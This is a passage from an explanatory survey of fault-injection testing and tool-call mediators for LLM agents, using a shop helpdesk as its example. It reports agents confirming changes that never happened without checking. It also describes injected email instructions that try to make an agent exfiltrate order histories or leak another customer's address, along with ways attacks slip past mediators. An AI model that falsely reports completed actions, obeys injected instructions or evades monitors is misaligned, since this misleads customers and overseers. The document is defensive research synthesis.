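| Explicit error | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong value in a normal response | 28% | 18% |

The agents coped well only with explicit faults that a simple retry fixed. They had more trouble with the wrong values, even when one more call would have returned the right answer, which suggests that the models mostly failed to notice the errors.

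The warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on tasks with a transient wrong value from 6.75% to 43.25%. Averaged over all four kinds of fault, it raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 31% to 44% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 22% to 42%. Both models completed at least 70% of the tasks when no faults were injected, so a warning in the prompt is easy to add and helps, but most of the drop in success remains.

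Among six open-weight models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size came with 17.9 percentage points more success on fault-free tasks but only 4.9 points more recovery. The models come from several developers, so differences other than size may contribute to this trend. The small gain in recovery is reasonably consistent with the MCP-Injector result, because that experiment could not have detected an effect of this size.

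Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, asked why agents fail when recovery is possible. Their benchmark, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks with five kinds of fault:

- the tool no longer matches its documentation;
- arguments get lost or changed on the way to the tool;
- the tool times out or crashes;
- the result arrives in an unexpected format;
- two sources disagree.

Every task remains solvable, but the best of twelve models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved only 51.3%, and GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%. On average, the models solved 58% of the tasks with an unexpected output format but only about 26% of those with lost or changed arguments.

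On a subset of 200 tasks, Tian and colleagues gave five models a second chance after each failure. Ten more rounds without further information raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, while a short explanation of what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Once the agents knew what the fault was, they could often work around it, so diagnosis seems to be the main obstacle. This is a reason for the helpdesk's order service to return "temporarily unavailable, retry in 30 seconds" instead of a generic error, though a clearer error message doesn't help when a tool returns a wrong price.

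### Faults in model calls and between agents

Faults can also enter through the model's own responses. AgentChaos (2026) injects them where the agent receives output from the model's provider, for example by cutting a response short or returning an empty one. In tests on five agent systems with four models, the injected faults lowered the success rate by up to 50 percentage points, and the most conspicuous faults weren't the most harmful. Truncated and empty responses spread through the system without raising an error. They were also hard to trace afterwards, and diagnostic accuracy for truncation was only 4.3%.

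If the shop splits its helpdesk into an intake agent and a payments agent, messages between them can also go missing. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) includes such communication faults in a broader set of multi-agent failures. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied them in more than 29,000 runs of 100 tasks. They delayed, dropped or altered instructions, tool results and evidence sent between agents. Among the failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that something was wrong. When a message arrived with part of its content missing, that share rose to 76.2%. The payments agent might, for instance, receive a well-formed refund request that no longer mentions the customer's earlier refund.

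The arrangement of the agents mattered far more than the model. Under communication faults, the success rate was 53.0% for a flat arrangement and about 3% for both a sequential chain and a hierarchy. Most of the flat arrangement's advantage came from cases where later agents could still get the evidence they needed by another route. On the same faulted tasks, switching to the flat arrangement rescued 19% to 27% of the failures, while switching the model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%.

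The earlier *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) seems to contradict this. In that study, the hierarchical structure was the most resilient. Its performance fell by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. But that study put mistakes into the agents' responses, while Zhou and colleagues damaged messages in transit. A supervising agent may spot another agent's mistake but have no way to restore a message that never arrived. The best structure therefore probably depends on which fault the developer expects.

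The percentages in these studies aren't comparable, because the faults, tasks and scores differ. But several of the studies suggest that agents handle a visible error better than a response that looks normal but is wrong or incomplete. They also suggest that using a larger or different model helps little, and that giving the agent a second way to get the evidence helps more. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a toolkit that developers can use to look for these problems. It injects faults into tool calls, model calls and messages between agents, and saves matching traces with and without the fault, but users still have to compare the traces themselves.

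### What it means for an agent to believe a fault

Suppose an agent believes a false tool result in 72% of test runs. It may have ignored evidence against the result, or it may never have seen any. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) separate these cases in *SSCBench*. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on retail and airline tasks from τ-bench, for a total of 1,191 runs with faults.

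One injected fault is an update that reports success but never happens. For example, a customer asks the agent to change a flight. The agent calls the update tool, and the injector blocks the change but returns "success". If the agent reads the reservation again, it will find the old flight. It might do this before telling the customer that the flight has changed, afterwards, or not at all.

He and colleagues compare two moments in each run:

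- **Arrival of contrary evidence**, $T_E$, is the step at which the agent's context first contains enough to refute the false result. The evidence must come from a source at least as authoritative as the false result and concern the same reservation and the same request. The fault must not have altered it, and the agent must be able to see the contradiction from what it already knows.
- **First use**, $T_S$, is the first message or tool call after the fault that depends on the affected fact. Telling the customer about the new flight is a use, but reading the reservation to check it isn't.

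An agent adopts the fault if it treats the false result as true at least once. He et al. included a case only if they could show that the agent had a permitted way to get the evidence needed to check the result before first using it.

The first repetition of this test gave 141 runs, and the agent adopted the fault in 101 of them. The totals in the second column follow from the results for each model:

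| When the contrary evidence arrived | Runs | Runs in which the agent adopted the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use ($T_E < T_S$) | 57 | 17 (30%) |
| After first use ($T_S < T_E$) | 27 | 27 (100%) |
| Never | 57 | 57 (100%) |

The overall adoption rate of 72% is correct, but only the first row can support the claim that agents rely on a false result despite seeing the evidence, and the rate there is 30%. In the other 84 runs, the agent had not checked before it answered.

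The overall rate would also hide differences between the models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both adopted the fault every time, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro never read the reservation again, while GPT-5.6 Terra usually did so after telling the customer that the flight had changed. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the evidence first in all 29 of its runs and adopted the fault in only one. When a model saw the evidence could change between repetitions of the same case, so developers have to check this for every run.

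The repair depends on which of these failures occurred. If an agent never checks the record or checks it too late, the harness can require it to read the record before confirming a change. If the agent has already read the unchanged record and still confirms the change, another read won't help, and the developer needs a contract that compares the reply with the record.

A small change to the interface can greatly alter the result. He et al. ran matched tests with and without a cue that led agents to re-read the reservation. With the cue, agents re-read it in 61 of 115 runs, saw the evidence before first use in 54 and adopted the fault in 76. Without the cue, they re-read it in 18 of 115 runs, never saw the evidence before first use and adopted the fault every time. A benchmark that contains such a cue may therefore make an agent look more careful than it will be in production. Developers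 can also apply the finding by adding a reminder to the update tool's response.

**Evidence the agent has but doesn't notice.** In another SSCBench test, the injector moved the date of a return flight earlier. The same response contained the outbound flight, so an agent could infer that the return date was impossible. All 149 runs count as having the evidence before first use, and the agent adopted the wrong date in every one. This is much stronger evidence than the suppressed update that the agent failed to use available information. However, the information was available only in a weak sense, because nothing drew the agent's attention to the contradiction.

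An agent may correct a false belief only after acting on it. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence arrived after the agent first used the false information, the agent was no longer asserting at the end that the flight had changed. In 14 of the 17 runs where the agent had the evidence first but adopted the fault anyway, the false claim remained at the end. He and colleagues distinguish preventing an error, revising a belief and repairing the effects. If the helpdesk agent discovers that a refund never went through, it has revised its belief, but the customer still has an email promising the money.

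### Recognising these events automatically

Reading every trace by hand is slow, so He and colleagues tested whether automated oracles could do it. Three reviewers labelled 120 runs with faults, and a fourth settled disagreements. The oracles then had to detect whether the agent had adopted the fault and identify the first step that relied on it.

An LLM judge given the trace, the tool schemas and the policy scored an F1 of 0.64 for detecting adoption. (F1 combines the share of reported adoptions that were real with the share of real adoptions that the judge found; 1 is perfect.) When the judge also received a description of the injected fault and the evidence that would refute it, the score rose to 0.82. But it found the exact step in only 49% of the adopting runs. It also reported adoption in 16 of 20 runs where the fault was present but the agent had not relied on it, so it was partly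 detecting the fault instead of the agent's response to it.

An adapted version of AgentRx, a tool for diagnosing agent failures, also scored 0.82. It found at least 90% of the adoptions when contrary evidence appeared during the run, but only 9% when none did. In the test with the suppressed update, the agent never saw the evidence in more than half of the adopting runs, so it could miss most of the adoptions there. These errors also distort the comparison between groups, because agents that never check would appear to believe fewer faults than agents that check late.

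The researchers' own measurement procedure, which uses a written definition of each fault and the evidence that refutes it, did better. It matched the human labels for adoption in 111 of 120 runs and for the timing of evidence in 66 of 70. Much of this accuracy comes from specifying the fault before the test. Since the developer chose and injected the fault, the oracle should not have to infer what it was.

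### What a test report should state

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* advises developers to set acceptance criteria for each failure scenario, including the expected fallback, the acceptable loss of performance and the recovery time. Setting these criteria before the experiment makes it harder to explain away a bad result. AWS also recommends running such experiments at least monthly.

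The report should state the fault's type, persistence and location, and whether the task remained solvable. It should also count the runs in which the fault took effect. In the MCP-Injector experiment, 55 of the 450 runs assigned to the fault condition encountered no fault, often because the agent called no tools. The task-completion score fell by 60% across all 450 runs and by 67% across the runs that encountered a fault. Both figures are useful. The report should also give the agent's performance without faults, because an agent that already fails half its tasks may show only a small drop when the tools break.

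For claims about belief, the shop's report on a fault that confirms a new delivery address without saving it might contain these invented results:

| When the agent saw the old address | Runs | Confirmed the change to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Before replying | 85 | 15 |
| After replying | 25 | 25 |
| Never | 80 | 80 |

The agent confirmed a change that never happened in 120 of 190 runs. In 105 of those, it had not checked the address first, so the developer should begin by making the harness read the address back before the agent replies. If the agent then behaved as it did in the first row, it would still give a false confirmation in about 18% of runs, or 34 of 190. The developer would have to repeat the test to find out, because the agent may behave differently when the harness forces a check than when it chooses to check. The report should also state how often the agent corrected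 its message, how often it saved the right address before the parcel left, and how well the oracle agreed with a person on a sample of the runs.

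## Checking tool calls before they run

Regardless of how an agent performs in tests, the harness can submit each tool call the agent proposes to a mediator before running it. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the model proposes actions and the host application decides which to run.

Security engineers call such a checkpoint a reference monitor, an idea from a 1972 report by James Anderson. Every action that affects the outside world must pass through it, a property called complete mediation. The agent must not be able to alter the monitor or its rules. The monitor must also be small enough for people to check thoroughly, so a few fixed rules suit it better than a second language model.

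### Capabilities and verdicts

Paduraru and colleagues give each agent a capability set, which lists the services it may use and limits the arguments and the frequency of its calls. If $\text{cap}(a)$ is the set of capabilities that action $a$ requires and $K_i$ is the set that agent $i$ holds, the mediator authorises the action only if

$$\text{cap}(a) \subseteq K_i.$$

The helpdesk agent's set might hold the permissions in its least-privilege contract, with refunds further limited to the order on the ticket. The mediator also considers the current state, such as earlier refunds, and then reaches one of four outcomes:

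- **Allow:** the call runs unchanged.
- **Rewrite:** the mediator corrects the call within set bounds, for example by removing a card number from a reply.
- **Block:** the call doesn't run, and the agent receives an error.
- **Ask a person:** the call waits for approval. Paduraru and colleagues treat this as a special case of rewriting or blocking, and suggest it for payments, deletions, emails and grants of access.

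Suppose the customer with the broken kettle sends an email that also contains a hidden instruction to forward the order history elsewhere. The agent makes two proposals:

| Stage | Refund for the kettle | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed call | Refund $60 on the kettle order | Email the order history to an outside address |
| Required capability | Refund $60 on the ticket's order | Email that address |
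| In the agent's set? | Yes | No, it may email only the customer on the ticket |
| Recorded state | The order belongs to this customer, and $60 is refundable | Not needed |
| Outcome | Allow | Block |
| What follows | The shop pays $60, and the refundable balance falls to zero | The agent reads the reason for the refusal and continues with the reply |

If the agent proposed the same refund again, the call would still be within its capabilities, but the mediator would block it because the balance is now zero. A $250 refund on a more expensive order would go to a person.

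Now suppose the hidden instruction asks the agent to include another customer's address in its reply. The agent is allowed to email this recipient, so the capability test passes. To stop the email, the mediator needs information about where the text came from. Mediator designs differ mainly in how much of this information they have.

### Rules on a single call

In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, one rule requires the user to confirm a money transfer before it runs if the recipient isn't a family member. Other responses stop the agent, run a preset action or ask the model to reconsider. The check can use earlier steps, but most of the published rules test the current action, which makes them what Kekatos and colleagues call action-local policies. The response always follows when the check's conditions are met, so the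 protection depends on whether the check detects the danger.

In a 2025 test of AgentSpec, an agent given 750 risky coding requests tried to run 422 programs. Of these, 58 turned out not to contain the risk in question. AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of the other 364, or 91%. The researchers, acting as the user, then let another 58 run because they were harmless. They had written the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, so the rules would probably catch fewer unfamiliar risks. In a test with a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A check took one to three milliseconds, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

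*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that permit or forbid tool calls. A rule might allow a Slack message only if the recipient is Alice. Progent checks the rules that forbid calls first, and blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes Progent's policy for each task from the user's request, then proposes updates as the agent learns more. That model also reads untrusted text, so a hidden instruction could persuade it to add a permission. Progent therefore gives each update to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together. The solver looks for a call that the new policy $P'$ would allow and the old policy $P$ would not. If there is no such call, the update takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval. With $A(P)$ as the set of calls that $P$ allows, automatic updates always satisfy

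$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

This guarantees that the agent's permissions never grow without approval. The guarantee is useful only if the user's request is honest, the first policy is narrow enough, and the approver refuses harmful expansions.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% and largely preserved task success. In this test, Progent approved every policy expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the 1.0% shows that the model wrote good policies but doesn't test the guarantee. When people reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

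*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when writing such rules by hand, and that automatic updates depend on a model ignoring malicious text. The solver addresses the objection about updates well if somebody reviews the expansions, but it can't check whether the first policy was right.

### Rules over history and the origin of data

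Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a mediator called FORGE that can trace where a reply's contents came from. FORGE keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with an arrow from each event to the later events it may have influenced. Developers write policies in Datalog, a logical query language that can follow these arrows through any number of steps. One rule is:

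```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The rule blocks any action $a$ that sends something to an outside recipient and depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. The reply with another customer's address meets all three conditions. An ordinary reply might too, since it depends on the customer's email and on an order record. The shop would have to refine the rule so that customers can receive their own data.

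If the policy denies an action, FORGE never runs it. This guarantee holds only if FORGE checks every action and the graph faithfully records the relevant events. The graph may record dependencies that don't exist, because FORGE treats each model output as dependent on every message in the model's context. Once the agent has read an untrusted email, all its later actions in that context count as influenced by the email.

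On airline tasks from τ²-bench, FORGE raised average success across three models from 74.7% to 81.5%, probably because blocked agents received a reason and could correct themselves. On retail tasks, average success rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%. The median check took less than a millisecond, and the median task took at most 7% longer.

FORGE's rules work best when each tool has a clear purpose. A shell command, which a coding agent uses to control a computer, can start a program that reads files and contacts other machines, and none of this may be visible in the command's text. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running each command in a disposable layer over the file system and holding back its network requests. Tether records what the program asks the operating system to do and infers simple actions such as read, copy and upload. If the policy allows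 all of these actions, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the requests; otherwise, it discards both.

One rule allows an agent to upload only files labelled public. Suppose a coding agent uploads a public status report, copies a confidential inventory over it and repeats the upload. Tether allows the first upload, changes the report's label to sensitive when the agent copies the inventory, and blocks the second upload even though the command is identical.

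Sistla and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove seven properties of their test policy. One is that no permitted sequence of actions, however long, sends secret data off the local network. The proofs assume that Tether infers the actions correctly. They also rely on the operating system's kernel, the network proxy and the tracing software, which together are far too large to check thoroughly. The team therefore tested the inference on randomly generated workflows and repaired the gaps it found.

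Tether blocked all 344 attacks that it could model in two coding benchmarks, and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). On the same runs, Claude Code's LLM-based monitor, using Claude Sonnet 5, caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the monitor's instructions also included Tether's policy, these rates fell to 89.2% and 3.5%.

This is good evidence that a fixed policy can be more thorough than a model given the same rules. But Sistla and colleagues refined the policy on benchmark runs, and they replayed recorded runs instead of letting agents react to a refusal, so the results don't show how many tasks an agent would complete with Tether in place. The tracing tool also slowed the experiments considerably, and the team suggests a faster replacement.

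### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, a design from 2025, changes the agent itself. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, a planning model reads only the trusted request and writes a Python program that fixes which tools the agent will use and in what order. A separate, quarantined model reads the untrusted data and cannot influence that sequence. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the quarantined model also has no access to tools, and the software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every call.

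In the helpdesk, the plan might be to extract the order number from the email, look up the order, refund the damaged item and reply. An instruction hidden in the email couldn't add a step that emails an outsider, but it could still make the quarantined model return the wrong order number. The shop would therefore need a rule such as "refund an order only if it belongs to the customer on the ticket". The guarantee covers the plan and the permitted flow of data, and it assumes that the original request is trustworthy. That assumption is awkward for a helpdesk, because the email is also the request.

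FIDES, another design from 2025, labels data by whether it is trustworthy and who may see it. Its policy forbids consequential actions once untrusted content has entered the context, and forbids sending confidential data to people who aren't allowed to see it. If the labels are right and the system tracks them fully, injected text can't trigger a consequential call. But the policy would also prevent an agent that has read a customer's email from issuing the refund the customer asked for.

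Palumbo and colleagues measured this cost by running a version of the FIDES policy inside FORGE. They compared it with their own provenance policy, which checks whether the user requested the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. An action can pass even if the agent has read untrusted text. The agent used GPT-4o on AgentDojo, and all three setups repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results:

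| | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 83.7% | 14.1% | 5.9 s |
| FIDES policy in FORGE | 33.2% | 0.6% | 10.2 s |
| Provenance policy in FORGE | 62.5% | 0.9% | 7.7 s |

Both policies prevented most attacks, but the provenance policy preserved almost twice as many tasks. It still lost about a quarter of the tasks the agent completed without a mediator. Under this policy, the median running time rose by about 6% and the mean by 30%, so a minority of runs probably became much slower. The test covers only the FIDES policy. The full system can also hide tool results from the model, which might preserve more tasks.

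### Letting a model read and fixed rules decide

Some rules depend on facts that ordinary code can't easily extract, such as whether an address in a tool call came from the user or an email. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only to extract such facts. The model chooses from a fixed list of values, such as "user" or "untrusted content", and deterministic rules then decide whether to allow the call.

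The rules have three layers. Task permissions list the tools and resources that the task needs. Hard invariants apply to every task. For example, one blocks outbound network actions that derive from injected content. Procedural obligations require a further step, such as getting the user's approval, when the source or target of an action is uncertain.

Before deployment, an SMT solver searches all combinations of values for one that the rules allow but a stated safety property forbids. If it finds none, the rules are consistent with that property. The guarantee doesn't cover the extraction step, so if injected text makes the model label an attacker's address as the user's, the rules can produce the wrong decision even when they are applied correctly.

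Zhang and colleagues also reran Progent and an adapted version of CaMeL with four models: Qwen3.6-flash, MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and GPT-4o mini. They used both AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDyn's tasks change more as the agent works and often require it to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the four models.

| | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: successful attacks | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: successful attacks |
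|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 65–88% | 3.1–6.9% | 47–77% | 3.6–11.1% |
| ActGov | 61–76% | 0% | 43–67% | 0.4–0.7% |
| Progent | 39–82% | 0–0.8% | 3–22% | 1.1–2.9% |
| CaMeL, adapted | 18–31% | 0–0.2% | 0% | 0% |

The CaMeL results differ sharply from those in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, which calls CaMeL's drop in completed tasks "comparatively modest". Some of the loss may come from the adaptation. AgentDyn also suits CaMeL badly, because a plan written in advance can't include steps that the agent learns about only from a third party. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

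ActGov's lead is partly due to how the systems were tested. Zhang and colleagues developed its rules on half of each benchmark's attack cases, with GPT-5.5 proposing rules and people reviewing them. The other systems had no such preparation. The AgentDyn completion rates are all multiples of 1/60, which suggests that the test included all 60 user tasks, many of which probably appeared in the half used to develop the rules.

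In a further experiment with DeepSeek-v4-pro on AgentDyn, ActGov completed 60% of tasks with rules developed for AgentDyn, but only 10% with rules developed for AgentDojo. No attack succeeded with the AgentDojo rules, mainly because they blocked so much. A shop that adds a new tool or a new kind of request should therefore expect to revise its rules.

### Where mediators fall short

**Routes around the mediator.** FORGE gives no guarantee for channels that developers haven't connected to it. Progent's proxy mode requires no changes to the agent's code, but it can't protect tools built into the agent. The designers recommend putting the checks inside the agent's software, where Progent's library mode also covers built-in tools, and disabling any channel the mediator can't observe. FORGE can also add a password to an approved web request, so if the shop keeps its payment password only in the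 mediator, a refund call that bypasses the mediator will fail.

Attacks can also get through in the agent's final message if it isn't checked. In the AgentDojo test of FORGE, FORGE didn't check this text. After Palumbo and colleagues discounted fully blocked calls, all the remaining attacks concerned it. A helpdesk agent should therefore send its replies through the same email tool as every other message.

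Tether can describe most of what a shell command does, but a shell is too general to model perfectly. Seventeen of Tether's 74 false alarms came from searches that opened secret files, which it had to count as read by the agent. It also can't model what happens inside a database or in programs that keep running in the background, so Sistla and colleagues recommend blocking such actions or asking the user. The helpdesk can avoid the problem more easily by giving its agent a refund tool and no shell.

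Some harmful tool calls look like ordinary work. For example, a coding agent can write harmful code into a file it is supposed to edit. Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of the runs in one of their benchmarks and 22.1% in the other required a judgement about content that no formal monitor could make. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one seller's product. The usual response is to add a classifier or an LLM judge, which can catch more harm but also makes errors.

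**Rewrites that change the request.** Paduraru and colleagues allow the mediator to move an argument into a safe range. If a customer is owed $250 and the mediator reduces the refund to the $200 limit, the customer loses $50, and the agent may still confirm the full amount. Progent's default response avoids this by blocking the call and explaining why, so the agent can propose another one. The experiments on these systems didn't measure how often rewritten calls differ from what the user wanted. The shop would be safer using rewriting only to remove private data or turn a call into an approval request, and telling the agent about every change.

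Attacks are rare, so most alerts are false even when the error rate is low. Suppose 10 of the shop's 10,000 monthly emails contain an attack, and the mediator catches all 10 but also flags 4.7% of the rest, Tether's false-alarm rate on coding tasks. A person would then have to review about 480 alerts a month, only 2% of them real, and might soon approve them without reading.

Designers try to ask for human approval less often. In Progent's AgentDojo test, only 6% of policy updates needed approval, and developers can automatically approve expansions for tools they trust. Paduraru and colleagues reserve human approval for high-impact actions and allow a separate verifier to handle some of them. Manual review had a perfect result in Progent's test, which shows what careful reviewers can achieve but is weak evidence of how a helpdesk worker would perform near the end of a shift. The shop could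 measure this by adding a few harmless test requests that reviewers should refuse and counting how many they approve.

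## Turning written policies into rules, and the effect on task success

A mediator can enforce only rules that a program can evaluate, but companies write their policies for people. The airline tasks in τ²-bench come with such a policy, which includes the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." Before a program can enforce it, someone has to settle four points:

| Question | Answer for this sentence |
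|---|---|
| Which tool calls does it cover? | Calls that change a reservation's flights |
| Which fact does it depend on? | The reservation's cabin class |
| Where may that fact come from? | The reservation record, not the customer's or agent's word |
| What are the exceptions? | The customer may change the cabin if the flights stay the same |

The exception for cabin changes appears elsewhere in the policy, and the airline uses one tool to change both flights and cabins. A rule that blocks this tool for every basic-economy reservation enforces the ban on flight changes but also blocks the cabin changes that the policy allows. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) describe a policy compiler that produced such a rule. They audited refusals in otherwise successful runs and found that all 15 of this rule's refusals involved customers who wanted to change only the cabin. At least four were plainly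 wrong. The rule they wrote by hand for comparison contained the same error.

### How NOMOS compiles a policy

NOMOS turns a policy document into rules in four steps:

1. **Parse.** A program splits the document into clauses.
2. **Extract.** A language model proposes rules for each clause. It must pick each rule's condition from a fixed list that people prepared, such as "the cabin is basic economy", and name the tools the rule covers. It does this five times, and a later majority vote drops proposals that appear too rarely.
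3. **Resolve.** A program compares each proposed rule with the tools' schemas, then repairs or rejects rules that can't work.
4. **Materialize.** A program writes out the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

Only the second step uses a language model. The third step is necessary because the model often proposes rules that would break the agent. For example, the retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so the agent could never have authenticated anyone. NOMOS removes a tool from a rule if calling that tool is the way to satisfy the rule.

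The other checks verify that a rule requiring the customer's confirmation does not cover tools that only read data, that the tool accepts the argument the condition examines, and that the domain contains some way to satisfy the condition. NOMOS found such defects in 29 of 79 proposed airline rules and 7 of 53 retail rules, and ended with 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. In a separate test with all the checks turned off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. The checks examine one rule at a time, so two rules that each block the tool the other needs can still cause a deadlock.

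A rule can also pass these checks and still have the wrong meaning. NOMOS therefore replays the rules on recorded runs of an ungated agent and counts how often they would have refused calls in successful runs. In the telecom domain, the policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The compiler produced the opposite rule, which banned payment requests for overdue bills. In the replay, this rule refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs, and NOMOS flagged it. NOMOS did not flag the cabin error, which stayed below the 90% threshold.

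The finished gate takes facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages. If an email contains a hidden claim that the customer has approved a transfer, the agent might believe and repeat it, but the gate never records the agent's statements. However, the gate accepts structured fields in tool results as true, so it would also accept a false entry in a transaction history.

When the relevant fact is missing, a rule that forbids a call under some condition lets the call through, while a rule that requires a condition blocks it. The compiler therefore writes confirmation and authorization rules as requirements.

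### What the NOMOS gate changed

Yu and colleagues tested the gate with Gemma 4 26B as the agent and counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules. The share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. Airline success rose from 39.2% to 47.6% and pass^4 from 21.2% to 34.4%, but only the pass^4 gain is statistically significant. Retail success fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could be due to chance.

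*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports that the agent should refuse the request in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the gate raised success from 22.8% to 46.8%, while the number of changes the agent made in 250 runs fell from 413 to 28. Since 117 of the runs with the gate succeeded, the agent must have changed nothing in at least 89 of them. The gate clearly stopped bad changes, but the airline gain is weak evidence that it helps an agent serve customers whose requests are valid.

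### When the written policy is defective

A compiler enforces a policy faithfully even when the policy is bad. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own. Their first banking policy required the customer to confirm each change in a separate message. AgentDojo's users give a single instruction and never reply, so the rule blocked legitimate work, and the team had to rewrite the clause.

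The revised policy allows payments to anyone the user has named or who already appears in the account's history. No payment reached the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent sent an injected payment to somebody else in the history, which the policy permitted, so the gate correctly allowed it. To stop such payments, the bank would need a rule that ties each payment to a specific request.

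A rule that suits one kind of work can also fail in another. In three further suites, the policies mostly limited the agent to changing targets the user had named. On Slack tasks, where users often ask the agent to follow a link or write to a channel it finds by reading, the success rate without any attack fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. In banking, where users usually name the payee, it fell from 79.2% to 70.8%.

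### Generated guard code and LLM verifiers

Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, compile a policy into ordinary code that runs before each tool call. According to Yu and colleagues, a language model writes the code along with examples of permitted and forbidden calls, then revises the code until it passes tests based on those examples. These tests can catch errors of meaning that a schema check can't. But if the model misread the policy, its tests may contain the same misreading. The team released the method as the ToolGuard library, which Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* offers as a component for building agents.

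PolicyGuard keeps a language model in the mediator. Before deployment, one model turns the policy into a checklist for each tool. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call that would make a change, a second model reads the whole conversation, marks each checklist item as met or not met, and either allows the call or blocks it with a message naming the missing step.

Kang and colleagues argue that the verifier must see the conversation because 29 of the airline policy's 43 requirements depend on what people said or what earlier tools returned. In a version without the checklist, they removed the dialogue from the verifier's input, and none of 104 runs that required a change succeeded. They also compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard on the share of airline tasks that agents completed in all four attempts:

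| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard hurt Claude Sonnet 4.6 by blocking legitimate changes. On tasks that required a change, Claude's score fell from 50% to 19%. PolicyGuard avoided this loss, but for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, all of its gain came from tasks that the agent should refuse. PolicyGuard's gain is significant across the three models together, but not for each model separately.

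The comparison may also be unfair to ToolGuard. Kang and colleagues treat it as having no access to the conversation, but *PolicyGuide* (2026), a later paper by the same team, lists it among the systems that can use conversation history.

Yu and colleagues rebuilt a PolicyGuard-style verifier and found no significant difference in task success between it and the NOMOS gate. The verifier made runs 74% longer and needed a model call for every proposed change. When it used a small local model, pass^5 was 16%, compared with 32% for the gate. A company that wants to keep its data on its own machines therefore has a good reason to prefer fixed rules, at least for clauses that rules can express.

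### Four small Python checks

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) shows how blocking a call can make a task easier to complete. Many of τ²-bench's airline tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. If the agent cancels a non-refundable booking, the tool reports success and the final database is wrong. In 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures, the final state was wrong although no tool had returned an error.

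The researchers wrote four short Python functions that read each proposed call and the current database, then either allow the call or reject it with a reason. They counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoids the call.

| Check | What it blocks | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that the fare, timing, insurance or flown-flight rules protect | 161 of 161 |
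| Read before write | Changing a record the agent hasn't read | 70 of 90 |
| Baggage | Wrong charges for bags, or removing bags | 2 of 42 |
| Passengers | Changing the number of passengers | 9 of 9 |

GPT-4o mini attempted each of the 50 airline tasks five times, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. The checks raised its success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks the agent completed five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%.

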